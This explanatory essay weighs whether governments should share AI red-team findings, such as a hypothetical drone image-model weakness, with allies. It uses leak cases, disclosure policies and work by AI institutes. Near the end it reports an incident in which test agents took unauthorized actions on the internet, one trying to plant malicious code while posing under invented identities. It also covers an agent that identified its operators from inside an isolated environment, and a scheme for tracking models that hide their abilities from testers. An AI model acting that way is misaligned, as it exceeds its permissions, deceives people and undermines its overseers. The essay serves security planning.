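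In a later Canadian case, Cameron Ortis, a senior intelligence official in the national police, received a 14-year sentence for leaking secrets. A prosecutor called his conduct a betrayal of Canada's Five Eyes partners, according to CTV News' *Former RCMP intelligence official sentenced to 14 years in jail*.

The Delisle case strongly supports the first premise. The United States put intelligence on a network that Canadians could read, and one of them sold it for more than four years. But additional governments also bring more investigators, and the tip that helped catch Delisle came from Washington.

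Three of the best-known leaks since then came from Americans. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, copied a huge number of classified files, many of them British, and gave them to journalists. Police at Heathrow Airport later seized encrypted files from the partner of one of those journalists, and a British official told the High Court that they included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents.

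Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023, including some about the war in Ukraine and some marked NOFORN. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, but his superiors failed to stop him. He received a 15-year sentence in November 2024.

Snowden and Teixeira had technical jobs that gave them broad access to the networks where the documents were stored, and neither was a typical intended reader. If the Navy sent the drone report to 20 British engineers, it would also have to trust the people who maintain the engineers' computers. This is another reason to count networks as well as readers.

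In October 2024, CIA analyst Asif Rahman leaked two Top Secret documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran. He printed them at work, took them out of the building and photographed them, and they appeared on the messaging app Telegram the next day. In June 2025 a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison. The documents were marked for release to the Five Eyes, but the marking did not contribute to the leak, because Rahman could have read them even if they had been marked NOFORN.

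These cases don't show that Americans leak more than Canadians. The United States has far more people with clearances than its allies, so it would have more leakers even if every country were equally careful. The list also includes only leaks that became public or whose source was caught, so it omits any British or Australian official who has been quietly selling secrets for ten years. No one can calculate a leak rate either, because no one knows how many millions of shared documents stayed secret over the same period.

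Serious leaks have come from the owner's own staff. If an American official withholds a report from Britain, anyone in the United States with access could still leak it.

Allies could also argue that sharing with Washington risks leaks. Besides the British files Snowden leaked, Byman lists sensitive British intelligence that reached American journalists in 2017 and Israeli information about Syria that President Trump disclosed. If Britain had red-teamed the drone first, its officials would have had good reason to hesitate before sending the results to a country where more than four million people are eligible for access to secrets.

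For the Five Eyes, the second premise is plausible but unproven, because there is no good evidence that these allies are either safer or more dangerous than the United States. The premise is stronger for some other partners. Byman notes that Russia has repeatedly penetrated Poland's intelligence and security services since the Cold War, and that some NATO members are reluctant to share with Turkey and Hungary because of their links with Russia. But Herbig's figures show that Americans have also spied for Russia, China and Cuba, so any difference between these partners and the United States is one of degree.

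### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program is a closer comparison with sharing red-team findings, because it shares technical weaknesses before everyone has a fix. Microsoft gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare protections for their customers.

In May 2025 a researcher won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for demonstrating a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on July 7, hours after some members of the program had received details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but hackers found a way around it, and the company had to issue a better one, ProPublica reported.

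The flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). According to Cyber Security News, attackers compromised more than 400 systems, and victims included the US Department of Energy, which told reporters that the effect was minimal. Microsoft attributed much of the hacking to groups linked to China.

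Microsoft investigated whether a member of the program had leaked the details. The timing is suspicious, particularly because the attacks started before the patch was public, so the hackers could not have worked backward from it. But people outside the program had known about the flaw since May, and the hackers might have discovered it themselves. Microsoft does not appear to have announced its findings.

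Microsoft restricted the program anyway, limiting early access in July for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those companies now get a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the attack, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

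Microsoft's new rule treats some readers as far riskier than others. An honest security engineer in Shanghai may still have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw, because the law requires it. Exposure through such a reader is almost certain, so adding a hundred engineers in London would be safer than adding one in Shanghai. An American official deciding whether to share a report with an ally should likewise ask what the ally's laws could force it to hand over, and to whom.

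Microsoft also kept the program going, as it had in 2012 when it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPtech, for leaking attack code. Microsoft presumably thinks the warnings still prevent more harm than they cause. That judgment depends partly on the short gap between sharing a flaw and releasing a patch. Even that gap may have been long enough for the attackers in July 2025, and a weakness in a drone could stay unrepaired and dangerous for months or years.

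### When sharing is worth the risk

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the benefit of sharing, how much sharing raises the chance of a leak, and the damage a leak would do. Sharing is worthwhile when its benefit is greater than the added chance of a leak multiplied by the damage.

In the illustration, going from 200 American readers on one network to 1,000 readers on five networks raises the yearly chance of a leak by about 4.6 percentage points. Sharing with the other four Five Eyes countries for a year would then be worthwhile unless a leak would do more than about 21 times as much harm as the sharing did good.

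That could easily be true of the drone report. Sharing it might help Britain spot a few vehicles that the software would have missed. If the method leaked, an enemy could hide vehicles from every American, British and Australian drone of that type until the developer fixed the software. But if British troops were about to move through territory where the enemy already disguised its vehicles, the benefit could be large and immediate.

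The calculation should be done separately for each ally. Suppose each country adds 200 readers and one network. Sharing with Britain alone adds about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of a leak, so the damage from a leak would have to be about 85 times the benefit to Britain to justify refusing. Australia adds about the same risk and would benefit about as much, because it flies the drone too. Canada and New Zealand each add about the same risk, but they have no drones to repair. Releasing the full report to all the Five Eyes countries could therefore be wrong even if sharing it with Britain and Australia was right.

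The added risk also depends on how long a repair takes. If the developer can fix the drones in three months, sharing with all four allies adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a leak before the fix. If no fix exists, the risk accumulates, and over ten years the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with only the American readers and 45% with all five countries.

The leak argument is therefore strongest for weaknesses that nobody knows how to repair. An ally can still respond to such a weakness by changing how it uses the drone, but it gets most of the benefit in the first few weeks, while the risk of a leak lasts as long as it keeps the report.

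Sharing can also reduce the damage from a leak. In the illustration, the report has a 1.2% chance of leaking each year before any ally sees it. If an American leaked it, British crews who didn't know about the weakness would go on trusting the drone. If they had been told, they could already have thermal cameras or human observers in place. This protection should count as a benefit of sharing, though a small one if the risk of an American leak is really that low.

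Nobody can measure most of these quantities for a real report, but the calculation is still useful because it makes officials say which one justifies a refusal. An official who thinks the ally would gain nothing should be able to explain why, and one who thinks a leak would be catastrophic should have a plan in case an American leaks the report.

### How governments decide about software flaws

The United States and Britain have both published rules for a similar decision. When their agencies discover a flaw in commercial software, they must choose whether to tell the manufacturer, so it can protect everyone, or keep the flaw secret and perhaps use it for spying.

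The White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. When deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret, representatives of those agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether a patch is likely to work, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. They also consider how relations with other countries could suffer if people learned that the government had known about it. Each year, the agencies reconsider the flaws they have kept secret.

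The charter says that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. It also lists options between telling the manufacturer and telling nobody, such as informing American and allied governments at a classified level. Britain would want something very close to this for the drone.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in November 2018. It too favours disclosure by default, and officials need a good reason to keep a flaw secret. They consider whether it can be fixed, how much it would help intelligence work, and how much risk it poses to people in Britain and elsewhere. They review secret flaws at least once a year. If a partner country has already put a flaw through a similar process and shared it with GCHQ, the British normally do not review it again. This exception implies that close partners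 do share such flaws, and it leaves the decision with the partner that found them.

These processes are a useful model for red-team findings because they require officials to compare the harm of secrecy with the harm of disclosure. Under NDP-1, officials also weigh benefits and risks, but the information starts out closed and the benefit they consider is to the United States. NDP-1 also has no obvious equivalent of the yearly review. If the Navy refused to give Britain the report because there was no fix for the drones, officials might not reconsider once a fix was ready.

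The comparison is imperfect because telling a software company about a flaw usually leads to a patch, while telling Britain about the drone does not repair it. The main drawback of disclosing a software flaw is losing a spying tool, but with the drone report it is the risk that an enemy gets it. It is also unclear whether either process would cover an image model that fails to recognize disguised vehicles, since both governments wrote their rules with ordinary software and hardware in mind.

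Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the processes work. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to a short official summary. Ten of them had first gone through the process in earlier years, so the reviews do sometimes change earlier decisions. The summary did not give the number of flaws that agencies kept secret.

### The cost of refusing an ally

Supporters of pooling can reply that refusing to share also does damage, though no government counts that damage the way the Justice Department counts leaks. An ally that is refused a report may have less reason to share its own. If the Navy kept the drone's weakness from Australia, Australian testers might be slower to tell the Navy about a failure they found in red dust.

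Byman gives the example of a North Korean submarine that landed commandos in South Korea in 1996. According to South Korean press reports, Washington withheld detailed intelligence about the incident to avoid raising tensions. Worries about such withholding contributed to South Korea's decision to develop its own ability to intercept communications. Similar doubts seem to be spreading. US allies are reassessing their intelligence needs and moving toward greater autonomy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026).

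Greater autonomy could help red-teaming, because allies that run their own tests may find different weaknesses. But they would have less reason to send the results to Washington.

Refusing to share a report would do the most damage if the ally learned the truth after a disaster. If British soldiers died in an ambush by vehicles that the drone had missed, and a journalist later revealed that the Navy had known about the problem for a year, British ministers would find it hard to defend buying more American software. The journalist might have learned of it through the kind of leak that the refusal was meant to prevent.

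Opponents can answer that alliances usually survive such quarrels, while a lost technical secret can't be made secret again. Byman finds that almost all the American leaks he describes damaged cooperation only briefly. An ally that depends on American intelligence may complain about a refusal, but it can't easily get that intelligence elsewhere.

They can also point out that average leak rates may be badly misleading for this kind of document. Russia or China would probably try much harder to steal instructions for defeating a drone than to steal an ordinary report, and could target whichever ally had the weakest security. A leak to a newspaper at least warns the owner to change the system, but the Navy might not find out if a spy succeeded. Delisle sold secrets for more than four years before his arrest, and American commanders could likewise spend years relying on a drone that the enemy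 had learned to fool.

This is a good argument for refusing the full report to allies that have little use for it or weak security, especially while there is no fix. It is much less convincing for Britain and Australia, which fly the same drone, often fight beside American forces, and do not have a clearly worse record on leaks than the United States. Alliances have survived past leaks, which also supports sharing because it suggests that a leak from London would probably not end the partnership.

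The fear of leaks can also make officials restrict the wrong people. A foreign official told Byman that leaks from American sources lead to tighter limits on what foreign partners may see, even when those partners had no part in them. After an American leaked the drone report, cutting off the British would do little to stop the next American leaker. British crews would also lose access to later warnings just when an enemy was most likely to know about the weakness.

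## Ways to share part of a report

The Navy can give Britain something useful without handing over the whole drone report. It could share part of the report, let British engineers read it without keeping a copy, or share something else, such as the test or the repaired software.

| Option | What the ally learns | What a leaker could take | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear-line version | The main conclusions | The same conclusions | The method and the evidence |
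| Report written for release | Every paragraph approved for that ally | The same paragraphs | Some of the writer's time |
| Showing without a copy | Whatever a reader can remember | The idea behind the attack, but not the images | The means to repeat the test |
| Liaison officer with the test team | How the testers worked, including what failed | One person's knowledge and notes | Some of the testers' privacy and time |
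| Sharing the test | How its own system performs | The test, with any attacks in it | The owner's results |
| Sharing only the fix | That the software has changed | The old and new versions, to compare | Any way to judge the repair or past missions |
| Waiting for a fix | Everything, but late | Little of use against repaired drones | Months of warning |
| Testing together | The joint results | Either country's copy, perhaps with both countries' secrets | Sole control of the results |

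### Tear lines and writing for release

A tear line divides a report in two, with the full text above it and a less sensitive version for a wider audience below. The name comes from paper reports, whose lower part an official could tear off and hand over. Intelligence agencies use tear lines mainly to share a conclusion without exposing its source.

A tear line would suit paragraph 4 of the drone report. The agency could keep its account of what the rival knows above the line and write below it only that a rival may know about the weakness. A tear line would help much less with paragraph 3, where the danger is in revealing the content rather than the source.

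Writing for release from the start means planning each paragraph around who will be allowed to read it. Paragraph 5 instead combines instructions for the developer with advice for drone operators. Because the instructions hint at the method, officials approved the whole paragraph only for Australia, Britain and Japan, so Canadian commanders who rely on American video don't get the advice. If the writer had split the paragraph in two, officials could have released the advice to all the Five Eyes and limited the instructions to those three countries.

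A writer who expects allied readers may leave out awkward details, so that even American engineers never see them. A test office can avoid this by finishing a complete technical record first and drafting the releasable report from it.

### The drone report in three versions

Suppose the writer splits paragraph 5, and officials approve new wording for each group of readers. The supplier is the American company that developed the image software.

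| Paragraph | For the Five Eyes | For NATO | For the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The weakness | The software misses disguised vehicles. | The software can miss vehicles. | The software misses disguised vehicles. |
| 2. The effect | Detection falls from 92% of vehicles to 41%. | Detection can fall below half. | The same figures, with results for each angle, distance and type of light |
| 3. The method | Cut, but Australia and Britain get it in an annex | Cut | In full, with some of the test images |
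| 4. The intelligence | A rival may know about this weakness. | Cut | Cut |
| 5. The fix | Check important roads with a thermal camera. | Do not use this video alone to decide that a road is clear. | The instructions for retraining the software |

Among the Five Eyes, Canada and New Zealand don't fly the drone, so they have no use for the method or the retraining instructions. Australia and Britain get both in an annex. The intelligence agency must still consent before the sentence about the rival is shared.

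**NATO.** This version may reach 31 foreign governments, most of which will see only the drone's video. The writer has dropped the word "disguised" because an enemy would learn from it what to work on. The writer has also cut the advice to use a thermal camera, because an enemy could infer from it that the disguise fools color cameras but doesn't hide heat.

A commander loses very little useful information if a report says "below half" instead of 41%. In the earlier road example, a clear picture still left a 37% chance of a disguised vehicle. Knowing only that the detection rate is below half, the commander can work out that this chance is more than a third, and should make the same decision.

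The vaguer first paragraph has a more serious drawback. A commander who reads that the software "can miss vehicles" may assume the problem is fog and trust the software on a clear day, when a disguise would work just as well.

**The supplier.** The supplier gets the most dangerous material because it is the only reader that can retrain the software. It needs results for each angle and distance to know which images to collect. The Navy withholds some of the test images so that it can later check the new version on images the supplier has never used.

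The company doesn't need to know what the rival knows or how crews work around the problem, and a thief could learn something about American tactics from the workarounds. Since the company also sells to Japan, the Navy should specify in writing what the company may tell other customers. Export rules would apply again if any of the engineers were foreign.

### Reading rooms and liaison officers

Showing an ally the report without giving it a copy also limits how many networks hold the report. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, keeping 1,000 readers on one network instead of five cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5.8% to 2.0%. An American reading room open to allied engineers would therefore remove about two-thirds of the risk without excluding any readers. Most of that gain would disappear if the engineers logged in from home networks that an enemy could break into.

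The British would leave with their memories and perhaps some approved notes. They could explain the disguise to colleagues in London and try to copy it, but if the copy failed to fool the drone, they wouldn't know whether their drones were safe or the copy was poor.

A liaison officer represents one government at another's headquarters or test site, whereas an exchange officer fills a job on the host's staff. A British liaison officer who sits with the test team could learn details that are never written in a report, such as which attacks the testers gave up on and how long the successful one took. Those details would help Britain plan its own tests.

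The Navy still has to approve what the officer sees, and the officer would have to leave the room when the team discussed paragraph 4. Good access also makes the officer a valuable target for spies, since someone who has watched every test knows much more than the reader of one report.

### Sharing the test

Allies can also run the same test on their own systems and keep the results to themselves. UK AISI lets anyone use Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and in June 2026 it released other parts of its testing system as the Engineering Playbook.

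AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, describes a trial of shared tests. The nine participants included Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Commission. They ran public tests on AI agents and published the results without naming the models. In tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, agents passed about 60–70% of the time in the best combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. Readers can learn from this that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots without learning whose agent failed.

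The exercise was mainly about methods, and it showed several ways two governments could run the same test and get different results. One model did worse when testers increased the randomness of its output, while another model's results hardly changed. In the cybersecurity tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The AI models used as graders disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time on the fraud tests and about 28% of the time on the leak tests.

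An ally therefore needs the settings and the grading instructions as well as the questions. The institutes have since started to standardize these. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the institutes' international network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July. Of the network's ten members, only the United States is missing from the list of participants in the 2025 exercise.

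For the drone, the Navy could give Japan a test plan that covers how many vehicles to photograph, from what heights and angles, and how to score the software. Japan would supply its own disguises and learn how its own aircraft performs. A thief who stole the plan would learn only how careful testers work. But if the Japanese disguises were nothing like the one that fooled the American drone, a good score would give false comfort. Adding the Navy's disguise to the plan would make the test much better, but it would also give Japan most of paragraph 3.

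Testing together avoids some of these problems, because both governments see the same failure and can agree right away on how to score it. Allies have done this with robotic vehicles in the TORVICE trial. But each government exposes its system, its methods of attack or both to the other's staff.

### Sharing only the fix, or waiting for it

The Navy might send Britain new image software and recommend installing it without explaining why. British crews would be safer as soon as they installed it, even though nobody in Britain had read about the weakness.

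A leaked fix can still reveal the flaw. Attackers often compare the old and new versions of ordinary software to see what the developer changed. Someone with both versions of the drone's software could run them on the same pictures and look for vehicles that only the new version finds. A few thousand pictures might be enough to show that most of those vehicles were disguised.

Britain would also have no reason to install the update quickly. Many English hospitals failed to install the Windows patch in 2017 even after clear warnings, and an unexplained update is even easier to put off. British commanders wouldn't know to review past decisions that relied on clear pictures, and British testers wouldn't know to check whether the retrained software had become worse at finding ordinary vehicles.

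Waiting until the fix is ready and then sharing the full report solves most of these problems, but leaves British crews exposed until then. How long they wait depends on what the Navy means by "ready". The developer may finish the new software in March, the Navy may install it on its own drones by September, and Britain may need another three months after that. If the Navy releases the report only when its own drones are safe, British crews will still be flying the faulty version when the method reaches London.

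The Navy could instead warn Britain at once, send the fix when the developer finishes it, and release the method once both countries have installed the fix. It should also set a date to reconsider the decision, because an open-ended delay can easily become a refusal. Microsoft's early-warning program follows a similar sequence, though the time between steps is usually short.

### What a bare warning is worth

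Several of these options give an ally little more than paragraph 1. Britain would know that the software misses disguised vehicles, but could not tell whether this was true of its own drones or whether a repair had worked. British officials might suspect a commercial motive if the warning concerned a British product that competed with an American one. If the Navy sent twenty warnings like this a year, crews would probably start to ignore them.

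The Navy could let Britain check whether its repair worked without revealing the method. Britain would send its software to an American laboratory, which would run it on the secret images and return only a score. A hundred independent pictures would be enough to tell a working repair from a failed one. In 95% of such tests, the software would find between about 31 and 51 of the vehicles if its true detection rate were 41%, and between about 87 and 97 if it were 92%.

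Britain could check the warning itself by sending both the old and new software, without labels. If the warning was accurate, one version should score about 41%. Britain would have to let the Americans handle its software, and the Navy would learn how vulnerable the British drones were.

The opposite worry is that even a bare warning reveals too much to an enemy. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that leaked test results can steer rivals toward research they would otherwise have thought unpromising.

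Suppose, for illustration, that enemy engineers have ten ideas for defeating the drone, only one of which works, and that each takes three months to try. If they tried the ideas in random order, they would need 5.5 attempts on average, or about 16 months, to find the right one. If paragraph 1 leaked, they would try disguises first and finish in three months. If the NATO wording leaked instead, "can miss vehicles" might rule out only two of the ten ideas, and the search would still take more than 13 months on average.

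Paragraph 1 would give British testers the same head start as the enemy, but the testers can also try out disguises on the drone. A bare warning would therefore probably help Britain more than it would help a thief, at least until the enemy gets hold of the software. That is a good reason to send Britain the warning even if the Navy refuses to share anything else. The case is weaker for an ally with no test range, which could do little with the warning but could still leak it.

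### Proposals for AI institutes

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, was writing about the international network of government AI institutes, and about what its British and American members should tell the others. Her test has two main parts. Officials ask whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. The answers put it in one of three categories:

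- **"No brainers."** The institutes should share these by default. They include standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about how to run an institute.
- **The "gray area."** The institutes should decide case by case. This category includes early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and results for models that are already on the market.
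- **"High trust" information.** The institutes should not share this with the whole network for now, though they might share it with a particular ally. It includes results for unreleased models, access to those models, company secrets such as model weights, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

One reason to withhold the last category is to keep companies' trust. The institutes depend largely on voluntary access, and a company that sees its secrets spread across ten governments may stop cooperating. The other reason is the risk of leaks. A detailed report of a cyberattack on an AI company could show thieves how to steal its models, and test methods that bring out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse those abilities.

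Thurnherr would also keep some duplicated work, because institutes that all adopt the same methods may all make the same mistakes.

The network's published work since then fits the first category well. The testing software, the 2026 guidance and the 2025 exercise all concern how to test. Members may exchange more in private, but a government can't rely on the network for information about where a particular model fails.

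The proposal is less helpful for a red-team report because it sorts information mostly by type. The whole drone report would count as a test result, even though paragraph 1 is a warning and paragraph 3 is a recipe. Thurnherr suggests that less detailed incident reports might be safe to share, and she calls for finer categories in future work.

An earlier proposal, made by Pistillo and Stix in 2024, is closer to a sliding scale. It would break each dangerous ability of an AI model into the simpler abilities it depends on. They compare this to a burglar, who must be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and to pick locks before opening a vault. Each step falls in a zone, and the zones lead toward a "red line," a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

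The main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. An early zone covers a model that can reason about itself. Later zones cover a model that can hide its abilities from testers, and then one that can do so under close supervision. Companies would report each step to a government institute when they first detected it, before release. The government institutes, and any foreign institute that received the information, would protect it more strictly as a model approached the red line.

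The zones measure a model's abilities, not its weaknesses, but the same idea would work for the layers of a finding. Before they have a particular report to argue about, allies could agree on the security they expect for each layer, from the fact that a weakness exists to the images that reproduce it.

A weakness of the scheme would also carry over. The information requires the strictest protection just when other governments need it most urgently, so an ally with poor security would be cut off then.

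### Making it safer to keep findings

Better security can reduce the risk of a leak without excluding anyone. In the same illustration, with 1,000 readers on five networks, halving each network's chance of a breach lowers the yearly risk from 5.8% to 3.4%. Cutting the number of readers to 200 would lower it by much less.

The most detailed recent work on this is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study of outside testers' access to commercial models. It drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and it distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access includes everything, including the weights and training data.

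The study matches types of access to seven kinds of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen passwords or other credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. For each risk, it proposes controls and assigns them to the developer, the tester or both. Many of these controls are common in ordinary security, such as giving people only the data they need and for a limited time.

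One of its examples shows how sensitive files shared with a trusted group can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A folder of altered drone images could leak in the same way.

Google supported the study, which covers private evaluators and researchers but not government regulators. The severity ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The study focuses mainly on protecting a company's model rather than a government's findings, but its advice on credentials and expired access applies equally well to reports, since someone with a stolen password can copy a report as easily as a model.

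UK AISI had to improve its own security after an incident in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had given AI agents a hacking exercise, with internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

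The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and better-designed tests. On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing.

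The incident matters for storing findings because an AI agent with an internet connection could send out whatever it can read, although this was not a leak of findings and the agents did not break into the institute's other systems. In an experiment the institute reported in April, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of its research, despite the staff's precautions. A test office should therefore keep old reports well away from the computers on which it tests new models.

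The changes at UK AISI would not stop an employee from selling a report. The description of the changes also comes from the institute itself, so an ally that wanted to rely on them would need to inspect them or have an independent party do so. The institute says it intends to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an outside review of the incident.

Allies could make such checks easier by adopting common rules. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limiting what agents may do, rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using credentials that expire quickly. It also warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain an agent. If the Navy and its allies followed rules like these, an American official could judge a British test laboratory by the same checklist as an American one.
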